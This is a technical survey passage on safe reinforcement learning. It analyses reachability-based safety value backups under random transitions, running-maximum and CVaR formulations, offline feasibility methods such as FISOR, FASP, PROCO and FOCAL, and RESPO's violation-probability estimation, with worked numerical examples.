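This matters for the convergence proof of Rao and colleagues. They use the opposite sign for safety, so their backup has a minimum in place of the maximum over h, but the expectation is still inside it. Their Assumption 1 requires the sampled target to be unbiased, meaning that its average over everything random in the current update equals the exact backup.

This assumption is easy to satisfy for ordinary rewards because the target r + γV(s') is linear in V(s'), so a target computed from one sampled next state has the correct average. The safety backup is not linear, and its usual one-sample target has the average of the outside backup instead. The assumption also covers the target for the combined value of reward and safety, which again has an expectation inside a minimum.

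Rao and colleagues state that the assumption concerns the target itself. Their appendix uses the assumption in the convergence proofs for both values, where it ensures that sampling errors cancel over time. But the appendix does not construct an estimator that satisfies the assumption, and the polynomial argument shows that no estimator with a fixed number of samples can do so in general. The assumption holds if the next state is certain once the action and the disturbance are fixed, or if the learner knows the transition probabilities and computes the average exactly.

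If the assumption fails, a one-sample learner still converges for a fixed policy, because the outside backup is also a contraction, but it converges to the outside values. These are the more cautious of the two sets of values, so the failure does not by itself make the learned policy more dangerous than the theorem guarantees.

The inside value is a bigger concern. Rao and colleagues describe the states whose value has a safe sign as those from which the policy keeps the agent safe. With random transitions, the states with a safe sign would include A. Their final guarantee avoids this problem by also assuming that every action that might leave the largest feasible region has a value clearly on the unsafe side for at least one disturbance.

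That assumption can fail under the inside backup. Suppose an agent at A also has an action that always leads to B, which makes A part of the largest feasible region. The action that leads randomly to B or C can leave the region, but its inside value is 0, which is not clearly unsafe. Its outside value is 0.25. Defining the backup with the expectation outside would therefore help with both assumptions, although the rest of the proof would need rechecking.

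The paper's exact computation does not test any of this, because it uses a point on a line with 60,379 discrete states and deterministic transitions. The inside and outside backups are identical when transitions are deterministic.

### Carrying the running maximum

In general, a value that depends only on the state cannot give the mean of M. In the three-state example, the correct value of C is 0.5 if the trajectory starts there and 0.75 if it arrives through A. These values differ because the highest h so far differs, so an exact method has to track that maximum.

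Let z be the running maximum, the largest h that the trajectory reached before the present state. Let W(s, z) be the average of the larger of z and the largest h from s onward. Then

W(s, z) = E[W(s', max{z, h(s)})].

At the end of the horizon, W is max{z, h(s)}. The maximum now updates z, which is already known, and the backup only averages the future value. One sampled next state therefore gives an unbiased target.

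In the example, z starts at −1, the lowest possible h, and becomes 0 after A. B then has value 0 and C has value 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so A has value (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375, the true mean.

*CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) and *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* both add the running maximum to the state in this way, because a recursion on the original state can't compute the best achievable CVaR. The second paper notes that such a recursion can still exist for problems with special structure.

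The running maximum also lets ordinary reinforcement learning handle the problem. At each step, the agent receives a penalty of max{h(s) − z, 0}, the amount by which the present state exceeds the previous record. The penalties add up to M minus the starting value of z. From A, with z starting at −1, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at the start and another 1 if it later reaches +1. The average total is 1.375, so the mean of M is −1 + 1.375 = 0.375. An agent that minimizes the undiscounted sum of these penalties minimizes the mean of M. If it discounts them, it again gives too little weight to later violations.

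The same method also applies when the agent wants a high maximum, as in a design search where only the best design found counts. Suppose the best score so far is 0 and the next trial will score +1 or −1 with equal chance. The trial raises the expected best score to 0.5, because a score of −1 leaves the best at 0. The inside backup gives max{0, 0} = 0, which shows no benefit from the trial. This underestimate can make the search skip useful trials, whereas in a safety problem it makes the agent take too much risk.

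On a grid with 101 points per variable, adding z as an extra state variable multiplies the number of points by 101. A neural network needs only one more input, but its training data has to include the same states with different histories.

The policy also has to depend on z. Suppose a cautious action always leads to h = 0.2, while a bold action leads to h = +1 with probability 0.1 and h = −1 otherwise. When z = −1, the mean of M is 0.2 for the cautious action and −0.8 for the bold one, so the bold action is better. When z = 0.2, the means are 0.2 and 0.28, so the cautious action is better. The preference changes because M can't fall below 0.2 once the trajectory has reached that value, so even the bold action's good outcome gives M = 0.2, the same as the cautious action.

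This dependence is correct for the stated goal, but it can produce unwanted behaviour. After a violation of 0.2, the agent has no reason to avoid another one of the same size. V_h already had this problem in deterministic systems.

### The CVaR of the worst violation

The running maximum gives the exact mean of M, but a mean below zero is weak evidence of safety. It is more useful as a step toward the CVaR, the average of M over the worst fraction α of trajectories. Since max(M − t, 0) equals max{M, t} − t, the earlier formula for the CVaR becomes

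CVaR_α(M) = min over t of { t + (W(s, t) − t)/α }.

The number t takes the place of the starting value of z. For A with α = 0.5, the minimum is at t = 0 and equals 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. This matches the average M over the worst half of the trajectories, which consists of the 37.5% with M = 1 and another 12.5% with M = 0.

If the agent can choose actions, the calculation has two stages:

1. Compute the lowest achievable W(s, z) for every state and every z, working backward from the end of the horizon and choosing the best action at each step.
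2. For the starting state and the chosen α, find the t that minimizes the formula. The agent then starts with z = t and follows the actions from the first stage.

Starting with z = t makes the agent ignore any h below t, so it concentrates on the bad outcomes that determine the CVaR. The first stage does not involve α, so the same table works for every level of risk.

The idea of adding past cost to the state came from work on total costs. *Saute RL* (2022) credits Ott (2010) and Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who showed that the best policy for the CVaR of a total cost must depend on the cost accumulated so far as well as the present state. *Saute RL* starts its extra variable at the safety budget, so an agent can learn one policy for a range of budgets. According to the review *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), the method for the maximum cost combines the earlier approach for total costs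 with ideas from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

In their 2021 analysis of CVaR and safety, Chapman and colleagues avoid the running maximum by accepting a bound instead of the exact value. They bound the maximum by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the CVaR by a scaled expectation. We can combine the two as follows, for any κ > 0:

1. The sum of exp(κh(s_t)) over a trajectory is at least exp(κM), because M is one of the values of h in the sum.
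2. The sum is positive, so its average over the worst fraction α of trajectories is at most its overall mean divided by α.
3. The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality exp(κ CVaR_α(M)) is at most the CVaR of exp(κM).

Together these give

CVaR_α(M) ≤ (1/κ) log( E[Σ exp(κh(s_t))]/α ).

The right-hand side contains the mean of an ordinary sum, so the original state is enough to compute it. If the bound is at most zero, the CVaR is too, and the violation probability is at most α.

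The bound is more cautious than the true CVaR. Over the first three states of the example, with α = 0.5 and κ = 4, the bound for A is about 0.94, while the CVaR is 0.75. A larger κ tightens the bound on the maximum, but the exponential then gives the worst outcomes more weight, and the result approaches the largest possible violation, 1. The sum also grows with the length of the trajectory, so the bound needs a finite horizon.

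The 2019 method of Chapman and colleagues adds a confidence level to the state instead of the running maximum. It reduces the problem to a known one, minimizing the CVaR of a total cost. This gives an inner approximation of the set of states with acceptable risk, so the method can reject acceptable states but, when the computation is exact, doesn't accept ones with unacceptable risk.

### Weighting bad outcomes and tracking a budget

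Another way to keep the original state is to replace the ordinary average with one that gives bad outcomes more weight. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, do this in a filter that corrects the actions of several robots. For a random cost X, they use

R_β[X] = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

R_β is close to the mean when β is small and approaches the largest possible value as β grows. The paper applies it to a barrier function, which measures how far the system is from an unsafe region, and not to the worst-violation backup. In the three-state example, replacing the average in the inside backup with R_β gives A a positive value once β exceeds about 0.51. Unlike the ordinary average, R_β can err on the side of caution by overestimating the violation. At β = 2, it gives A a value of 0.52, above the true mean of 0.375.

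The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps. If the filter's condition holds throughout the region with a margin ε, the probability of leaving the region is at most exp(−βε) per step. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, βε has to be about 11.5. A higher β gives a stronger guarantee for the same margin but makes the condition harder to satisfy. The method also needs a known probability distribution over the possible dynamics.

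Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, keep the exact approach of adding history to the state. They limit the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget d. The extra variable b is the budget that remains, and the probability q of exceeding it satisfies

q(s, b) = E[q(s', b − cost of this step)],

with a time index because later costs count for less. As with the running maximum, the extra variable carries the history and leaves a plain average over next states.

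The computation needs a finite number of budget levels, so Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up. This rounding can only overstate a policy's risk. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi estimate them from samples and use the least favourable probabilities consistent with the data. The same estimates apply to every policy, so checking another one needs no new samples.

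With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, the rounding in Lu and Yi's main theorem leads to about 12,800 budget levels and 1,407 time steps, so the table has about 18 million entries for each original state. The theorem also assumes a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the check, and they do not claim that this search is fast.

A total cost requires this much detail because every small cost uses up part of the budget. For the worst violation, the running maximum would replace the remaining budget, and a coarse grid of h values may be enough. If only the sign of M matters, the extra variable needs just two values to record whether a violation has already happened.

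## Learning the feasible region from a fixed dataset

Most of the methods so far learn by acting, so they have to break the constraint, at least in a simulator, to find out what causes violations. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recorded steps, each containing a state s, an action a, the next state s', the reward and whether the constraint held. Learning from these records causes no new violations, and a company with driving or factory logs can reuse them.

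In the safety Bellman equation, the value of s' is the lowest Q_h(s', a') over all actions a', including actions never tried there. The network's estimates for untried actions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the minimum tends to select the ones that are too low. An untested swerve can therefore make a state look feasible when a crash is unavoidable, and an offline agent cannot try the swerve to correct the error. Logs may also contain few violations, because people usually step in before a crash.

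### The lowest value among recorded actions

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, address the problem of untried actions with a method called FISOR. It trains two networks for safety:

1. Q_h(s, a) learns the same discounted target as before, with V_h(s') in place of the minimum over the next actions, by minimising the squared error.
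2. V_h(s) learns a low value among the Q_h(s, a) of the actions that the data contains for s.

The second step uses expectile regression. The τ-expectile of a set of numbers x is the value v that minimises the average of w(x − v)², where the weight w is τ for numbers above v and 1 − τ for numbers below it. With τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary mean, and a higher τ moves v toward the largest number. FISOR needs the smallest, so it swaps the weights and minimises the average of

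L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

FISOR sets τ = 0.9, which gives weight 0.9 to actions with Q_h below V_h and weight 0.1 to the others. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have Q_h = −1 and half have Q_h = +1. V_h is then −0.8, where the weighted distances to the two values are equal (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8). This is close to the minimum of −1, and the calculation uses only recorded actions.

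Unlike a true minimum, an expectile depends on how common each action is. If 5% of the recorded actions have Q_h = −1 and the rest have Q_h = +1, V_h is about +0.36, so the state counts as infeasible even though the data contains a safe action for it. With these two values, the safe action must make up at least 10% of the records for the state to count as feasible.

When violations have a larger value, the safe action must make up a larger share of the records before V_h falls to zero. Zheng and colleagues use benchmark data that only labels states as safe or unsafe, so they set h to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average V_h was near zero. With these values, if the unsafe actions lead straight to a violation, the safe action has to make up about 74% of the records. This makes the learned region conservative in states where the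 recorded behaviour was often unsafe.

### Separate training for safety, reward and policy

A second pair of networks, Q_r and V_r, learns the reward values in the same way, but with an upper expectile. The policy then copies the recorded actions with different weights, where π_β is the policy that produced the data:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · w(s, a).

- If V_h(s) ≤ 0, the weight is exp(α₁(Q_r − V_r)) for actions with Q_h ≤ 0 and zero for all others.
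- If V_h(s) > 0, the weight is exp(−α₂(Q_h − V_h)), regardless of reward.

The policy is a diffusion model, like the one in *Safe Score Matching*. FISOR trains the network to predict the noise added to a recorded action, weighting the squared error by w(s, a). At run time, it draws 16 actions from the model and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

Unlike in RCRL, errors in the policy cannot spread to the value networks, because none of these networks depends on the policy.

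The separation can reduce reward, because Q_r ignores the constraint. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a forbidden area for a reward of 10 or a longer, permitted route for 6. At the junction both directions are safe, since the robot can stop before the forbidden area. If the data includes robots that drove through the area, Q_r is higher for the short route, and the new robot gets stuck at the area's edge.

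Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning. The benchmark counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays within a limit. Zheng and colleagues set this limit at 10 for robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks. FISOR was the only one of seven methods to meet the limit on every task. The limit allows some violations, however, and FISOR's average cost was 0.00 on only seven tasks. On one task in which a car pushes an object, it was 89% of the limit, or about 9 per episode.

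Zheng and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support the main design choices. Without a training signal in infeasible states, the cost on one navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit. With a simpler policy that outputs one average action plus random spread, the cost on the object-pushing task rose from 0.89 to 4.45 times the limit. They also replaced V_h with a discounted sum of costs, which should be exactly zero in the feasible region. Small network errors then made much of that region look infeasible, and a car's reward score fell from 0.73 to −0.33.

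### Credit for a lucky next state

Suppose the data contain only one action for a state where h = −1. That action leads to permanent safety (value −1) in 40% of cases and to a violation (value +1) in 60%. Ignoring discounting, its average value is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = +0.2, so the state counts as infeasible.

A simpler method might skip Q_h and fit V_h directly to the recorded outcomes with the reversed expectile. At τ = 0.9 it would give −0.71, and the state would look feasible although most attempts end in a violation. Expectile regression is meant to favor good actions, but this state has only one action, so it would favor the outcomes that happened to be safe. Actions that lead to this state from earlier ones would then look safe too.

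FISOR avoids this error if Q_h is accurate. The squared error in the first step makes Q_h(s, a) the average over next states, and only then does the expectile compare actions. The difference shows in the highest violation probability that each method accepts for this single action:

| Value of a violation | Separate Q_h, as in FISOR | Expectile of raw outcomes, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% | 90% |
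| +25 | 3.8% | 26% |

The second row uses FISOR's own values for h. With only two values of h, the average also avoids the error from the previous section, in which a safety margin cancels a violation, because the next values never lie on both sides of the present h. For a fixed policy, the exact result is

V_h(s) = −1 + 26 E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation, and γ^N counts as zero if there never is one. This is the constraint decay function from feasible policy iteration on a different scale. Without discounting it becomes −1 + 26φ, so V_h ≤ 0 means a violation probability φ of at most 1/26, or 3.8%. With γ = 0.99, a violation that can only happen 100 steps ahead may have a probability of up to 10.5%. The problem definition in FISOR allows random transitions, but its V_h has no average over them and promises zero violations. On a random system, even a perfectly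 trained critic would therefore accept some risk.

In practice, lucky outcomes can bias the estimate again when Q_h is a neural network. In a continuous task, the same state and action rarely occur twice, so the data usually contains only one next state for each pair, and Q_h has to average over similar pairs instead. Suppose the data contains ten nearly identical attempts, four of which ended safely. If the network memorises each outcome, it assigns −1 to those four and +1 to the other six, and the expectile is again −0.71. FISOR trains two Q_h networks and uses the higher estimate, but both learn from the same data and can memorise the same lucky outcomes.

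The benchmark results do not measure this effect. Of the 26 tasks, 17 come from Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, whose physics engines normally compute the same next state from the same state and action. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where surrounding traffic can look random to an agent that doesn't know what other drivers will do. The reported costs do not separate violations caused by unpredictable traffic from those caused by poor decisions.

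### Labelling danger from recorded trajectories

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, take the warning signal from the recorded trajectories themselves. For each recorded state and action, their method, FASP, looks at the next H steps and computes a feasibility score,

F(s, a) = E[max over t < H of γ^t c(s_t, a_t)],

where c is the cost. With a cost of 1 for a violation, γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a state and action count as unsafe if a violation follows within 13 steps.

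The score describes what the recorded driver did, even if a better driver could have avoided the violation. If a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap ahead braked gently and crashed, its state gets an unsafe label, although full braking would have stopped it in time. FASP also differs from FISOR in never selecting the lowest outcome, so it has no step that favours lucky transitions. A classifier trained on its labels learns how often similar records were unsafe, so an action with a 60% chance of a violation within the 13 steps should get an output near 0.6. But if the classifier flags only outputs above 0.5, an action with a 40% chance of a violation passes as safe.

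FASP then generates more state-action pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling the data. It keeps the pairs that look unsafe or unlike anything in the data. For these pairs, training raises the cost estimate and lowers the reward estimate, which is the pessimism in the title. The final policy maximises reward under a limit on expected cost, the kind of constraint that V_h was supposed to replace.

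The theory is inconsistent about randomness. The score averages over trajectories, and Tao and colleagues show that without discounting, it equals the probability of a violation within H steps. But they also assume that every doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps under any sequence of actions, and there they write the next state as a fixed function of state and action. Their recursion for F takes the highest score over the next actions, which overstates the danger because it assumes that the agent will choose badly.

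On nine DSRL tasks, FASP averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08 times the limit, while FISOR averaged 0.48 and 0.25. The cost comparison depends almost entirely on one task, in which a four-legged robot runs between boundaries. Tao and colleagues report a cost of 2.31 for FISOR on that task, while Zheng and colleagues measured 0.03. On the other eight tasks, FISOR's average cost was below 0.01, lower than FASP's. The gain in reward is more convincing because FASP's reward was higher than FISOR's on all nine tasks.

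They also varied how many steps ahead the labels cover. On a task in which a car drives in a circle, one step gave a reward of 1.03 but a cost of 2.40. With 14 steps the reward was 0.67 and the cost 0.02, and with 32 steps the reward was 0.53 and the cost 0.00. The tasks come from the same simulators as FISOR's, and the experiments vary the amount of data and the look-ahead but not the randomness of the transitions.

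### When the data has almost no violations

Both methods need examples of failure. If a safety driver always takes over in time, the log ends in states that would have led to a crash but contains no crashes, so an offline learner can't learn from it to avoid those states.

Xue and colleagues designed PROCO for data with at most 100 unsafe transitions, or none. It creates the missing violations in three steps:

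1. A large language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a cost function that also marks states near a violation as unsafe.
2. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the recorded data.
3. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts inside these learned models with some added noise. PROCO keeps the imagined trajectories that contain a violation and discards the others.

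The cost function must flag every recorded unsafe transition and a share of the safe ones that falls within a set range. If it fails either test, the language model receives the results and tries again. When the data contains no violations, every cost function passes the first test. A cost function that flags the wrong states could then pass both tests if the share it flags is within the range.

PROCO trains V_h with the same reversed expectile as FISOR. For imagined steps, the target for Q_h uses the highest V_h(s') across the models' predictions, so one model predicting danger is enough to make the target high, even if another predicts a lucky outcome. For recorded steps, Q_h averages over next states, as in FISOR. Because only trajectories with violations remain, unsafe actions also make up a larger share of the data, which raises the expectile and makes V_h more cautious.

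Taking the highest V_h across the networks' predictions protects against uncertainty about the model, but not against random transitions. Each network is trained to minimise the squared error to the recorded next state, so it predicts the average next state. Suppose a car on ice slides 2 m left or right with equal chance, with a barrier 1.5 m away on each side. Every slide ends in a collision, but the average next position is the middle of the lane. With enough data, all the networks predict this safe position, so even the highest V_h is low. A set of models that each predict a distribution of next states could represent both slides.

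Xue and colleagues tested PROCO with several offline algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. When the data contained only safe records, they report improvements of more than 400% in safety performance over the original algorithms. If the real transitions are random, their theorem about infeasible states doesn't apply, because models that give only one next state for each state and action can't include the true dynamics.

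### A faster policy with the same critics

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, which replaces FISOR's diffusion policy but keeps its safety critics, including the values −1 and 25 for h. FOCAL therefore averages over next states before it compares actions, and it can memorise lucky outcomes in the same way as FISOR.

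FOCAL replaces FISOR's exponential weights because they magnify errors in the critics. With α₁ = 3, overestimating an action's reward advantage by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 4.5. FOCAL instead trains a conditional variational autoencoder to reproduce the recorded action plus a small shift. The shift is in the direction that raises Q_r in feasible states and lowers Q_h in infeasible states.

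FOCAL leaves out records in which V_h(s) > 0 but Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, treating them as inconsistent because V_h should be the lowest Q_h. But an expectile lies above the minimum, so such records can be correct. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are completely safe and the other half lead straight to a violation. At τ = 0.9, V_h is about +1.6, so the state counts as infeasible. FOCAL then excludes the safe actions from policy training and tries to improve the dangerous ones. In the same state, FISOR would give the safe actions nearly all the weight.

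A check at run time can repair some of this. FOCAL generates several actions and takes the one with the highest Q_r among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest Q_h. It also generates less varied actions as V_h approaches zero, so it stays close to typical recorded behaviour near the boundary. Under the exact formula above, a 2% violation probability without discounting gives V_h = −0.48, which roughly halves the spread of the random numbers FOCAL starts from.

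On 26 DSRL tasks, two of them different from those in the original test of FISOR, both methods stayed within the cost limit every time. These are the averages for each simulator, with cost as a fraction of the limit:

| Simulator | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | FOCAL reward | FOCAL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
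| MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the robot tasks, but in traffic its cost was almost three times as high for about the same reward. Its clearest advantage is speed. It took 1.43 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR took about 18. The paper acknowledges that an average cost within the limit doesn't show that the constraint holds in every state. Like FISOR, FOCAL allows random transitions in its problem definition but not in its definition of V_h, and its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of those transitions.

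### Recorded emergency manoeuvres on a slippery surface

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* learns V_h from recordings of a real car. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle. Mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million steps, with collisions in roughly 35% of the trajectories. The constraint function h combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of whether the car is about to skid.

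The study's equations include a disturbance, such as an uneven road, and take the worst one at every step. The training target instead uses the single next state in each record, so Q_h learns an average over the disturbances that occurred during recording. Suppose a manoeuvre leads to a value of +1 on 5% of attempts and −1 on the rest. The equations give it a value of +1, but training gives about −0.9. The learned region therefore lacks the protection against the worst disturbance that its definition requires. Because h is graded here, large safety margins can also cancel violations in the average. FISOR prevents this by using only two values for h.

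The policy was trained in a simulator with constant friction and a fixed obstacle, not on the recordings. Positive values of V_h served as a cost, and the expected total cost had to stay below a limit. Over ten random seeds, every policy avoided the obstacle and reached the target beyond it without leaving the road or turning too far. When the cost came from the current h instead of V_h, only 70% reached the target. This supports using a value that accounts for future violations, at least when transitions are deterministic.

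The final test was on a real slippery surface at about 15 m/s, with the car's electronic stability control switched off. The surface was not perfectly uniform, so this test, unlike the simulator, included some real variation in the transitions. The learned policy reached a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s and a largest steering angle of 4.96 degrees, compared with 1.24 m/s and 11.25 degrees for a conventional planner. It also stayed farther from both the obstacle and the skidding limit. The study presents only one comparison case, which is not enough to estimate how often the policy would fail on such a road.

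## Learning the probability of a violation

A few test drives cannot show how often a policy would fail on a slippery road. An agent can learn this from experience if it estimates the violation probability φ instead of the worst violation. For a policy π,

φ(s) = P(h(s_t) > 0 at some time t ≥ 0, starting from s).

If s already violates the constraint, φ(s) = 1. If it doesn't, a violation can only come from the next state onward, and from a given s' its probability is φ(s'). Averaging over next states gives φ(s) = E[φ(s')]. Because a probability always lies between 0 and 1, one formula covers both cases:

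φ(s) = max{1(s), E[φ(s')]},

where 1(s) is 1 if h(s) > 0 and 0 otherwise. Ganai and colleagues prove this recursion in the paper on RESPO, where they call φ the reachability estimation function.

The formula has the same form as the worst-violation backup that gave a wrong value at state A, but here taking the maximum before or after averaging gives the same result. The first argument of the maximum is either 0, which is never above the possible next values, or 1, which is never below them, so the maximum either leaves all the next values unchanged or replaces them all with 1. In the worst-violation backup, h(A) = 0 lay between the possible next values of −1 and 0.5, so taking the maximum with each one changes only the −1. In the three-state example, B has φ = 0 and C has φ = 0.75, so A gets the correct value, (0 + 0.75)/2 = 0.375.

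For the same reason, one observed next state is enough for an unbiased target. In a safe state the target is φ(s'), whose average is E[φ(s')], and in a violating state it is always 1. This holds only while the estimates stay between 0 and 1. If a network gave −0.1 for half the next states and +0.1 for the rest, taking the maximum with 0 would raise the average target from 0 to 0.05. RESPO's network avoids this because its final layer can only output numbers between 0 and 1.

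### From transition tables to safety critics

Control theorists computed such probabilities long before anyone trained a network to estimate them. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) and Summers and Lygeros (2010) developed stochastic reachability, which finds the probability of staying safe, or of reaching a target safely, by dynamic programming. If the agent chooses its actions, the smallest achievable violation probability satisfies

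φ_min(s) = max{1(s), min over a of E[φ_min(s')]}.

Starting from 1(s) and applying the right-hand side k times gives the smallest probability of a violation within k steps. The computation needs the transition probabilities and an explicit representation of the state space, usually a grid. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* that these requirements rule out most robot simulators, which have many dimensions and supply only samples.

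*Learning to be Safe* (2020) replaced the table with a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future failure after taking action a in state s. The method, SQRL, trains the critic first, then uses it to restrict the actions of policies learning new tasks. In simulated control problems, SQRL had substantially fewer failures during learning than earlier methods.

The critic estimates the risk of a policy that the critic restricts. Fontanari and colleagues report that this circularity made SQRL's early estimates far too pessimistic. SQRL's designers had to compute the training targets with the unrestricted policy and keep a separate store of recent data.

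*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared safety critics with the exact solution for a point moving on a line. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe. The comparison also included the Conservative Safety Critic, which is designed to overestimate risk but is guaranteed to do so only on average, not in every state.

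Both critics estimate an expected sum of failure signals and treat it as a probability. Apart from discounting, the expected sum equals the probability of a failure if a failure ends the episode. The two can differ if failures can repeat, as when a car scrapes a barrier and drives on. If the car has a 10% chance of scraping the barrier five times and otherwise never scrapes it, the expected sum is 0.5 but the probability of a failure is 0.1.

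### What discounting does to a probability

Without discounting, the recursion for φ has false solutions, as the safety Bellman equation does. Setting φ = 1 everywhere satisfies it even if no violation can ever happen. Ganai and colleagues therefore learn a discounted version,

p(s) = max{1(s), γE[p(s')]}.

A violation now has the value 1, and each step before it multiplies the value by γ. If τ is the number of steps until the first violation, then

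p(s) = E[γ^τ],

with γ^τ counted as 0 if no violation ever happens. This is the constraint decay function from feasible policy iteration, averaged over trajectories. For a violation that is certain to happen, its values are:

| Steps until the violation | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps has almost the same discounted value as a 37% chance of a violation at the next step. This is one reason a single threshold works badly.

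The discounted value p(s) is still an exact probability, but of a violation before the run ends, if the run continues after each step with probability γ. At γ = 0.99, runs last about 100 steps on average.

So p never overestimates φ, and is zero exactly when φ is. Discounting therefore doesn't change which states an agent with zero tolerance accepts, provided its values are exact. An agent with a positive tolerance δ has to set its threshold on p below δ. If φ_T is the probability of a violation within T steps, then p ≥ γ^T φ_T, so accepting only states with p ≤ δγ^T guarantees φ_T ≤ δ. For δ = 1% and T = 100, the threshold is 0.0037 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0090 at γ = 0.999. The network has to be accurate to a few thousandths to apply these thresholds.

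### What RESPO optimises

RESPO combines the violation probability with an expected cost. Since its h is zero wherever the constraint holds, V_c(s) = E[Σ γ^t h(s_t)] is the discounted sum of violations. The objective is

maximise E[V(s)(1 − φ*(s)) − V_c(s)φ*(s)]
subject to V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 − φ*(s), for every starting state s.

V is the reward value, and φ* is the violation probability of the safest policy. As φ* rises, reward counts less and expected cost counts more.

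With deterministic transitions, φ* is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the agent collects reward and must never violate the constraint. If it is 1, the agent ignores reward and minimises V_c. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) minimises only the worst violation where φ* is 1, so an agent that has left the feasible region may stay outside. Ganai and colleagues prove that a policy minimising V_c will return to the feasible region if any policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1.

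The proof compares the total cost of returning within a fixed number of steps, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1, with the total cost of never returning, which grows without limit because the violations keep recurring. The growth requires an upper limit on the gap between violations, which exists if the system has finitely many states. Suppose returning takes ten steps at a cost of 10 each, while staying outside costs 1 every 50 steps. At γ = 0.99, the value used in RESPO's experiments, returning costs about 96 and staying outside about 1.5, so the best policy stays outside. At γ = 0.9999, the costs are about 100 and 199, so the best policy returns.

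Ganai and colleagues show the difference with a point that moves along a line, starting inside the limits but unable to avoid crossing them. RESPO's policy returned to the feasible region and RCRL's didn't. The comparison favours RESPO because Ganai and colleagues set the cost to 1 for every violation, large or small. The worst violation is then 1 from every state where a violation is unavoidable, which gives RCRL no information about which action is better there.

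### Five learned quantities at four speeds

The algorithm learns a reward critic, a cost critic, the policy, the estimate p and a multiplier λ. Unlike RCRL's multiplier, λ is a single number. The policy minimises, and the multiplier maximises,

E[(−V + λV_c)(1 − p) + V_c p].

Dividing the expression for one state by 1 − p gives −V + (λ + p/(1 − p))V_c. The estimate p therefore puts extra weight on cost, and the amount varies from state to state. It adds 1 to the multiplier at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99.

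The convergence proof requires the critics to learn fastest, followed by the policy, then p and finally the multiplier. If p learned faster than the policy, it would give the violation probability of the current policy, which may be higher than necessary. If p learned too slowly, the multiplier could grow so large that reward hardly affected the policy.

As in RCRL, the ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one must shrink to zero during training. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, smooth networks that can represent the true values, and a single policy that has zero cost from every starting state where φ* = 0. Under these conditions, the learned policy converges to a local optimum with probability one.

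In the experiments, the learning rates start at 0.001 for the critics, 0.0003 for the policy, 0.0001 for p and 0.00005 for the multiplier, and all fall linearly to zero. They are in the right order, but their ratios stay constant instead of shrinking.

The estimate p approaches φ* only as the cap on the multiplier grows. Ganai and colleagues calculate that λ is large enough to put safety before reward if it exceeds

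R_max / ((1 − γ) γ^T Δ P_min),

where R_max is the largest reward per step, T the length of an episode, Δ the smallest difference between two costs, and P_min the smallest positive probability of reaching a state at a given time. With R_max = Δ = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100 and P_min = 0.001, this is about 273,000. If the rarest event is ten times rarer, the required multiplier is ten times larger.

### The policy with the least expected cost

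Ganai and colleagues define the safest policy as the one with the lowest V_c, but that policy may not have the lowest violation probability. Suppose one action leads to a violation of cost 1 with probability 0.5, and another leads to a violation of cost 100 with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the expected costs are 0.5 and 10. The first action counts as safest, so φ* = 0.5, even though the second action has a violation probability of only 0.1.

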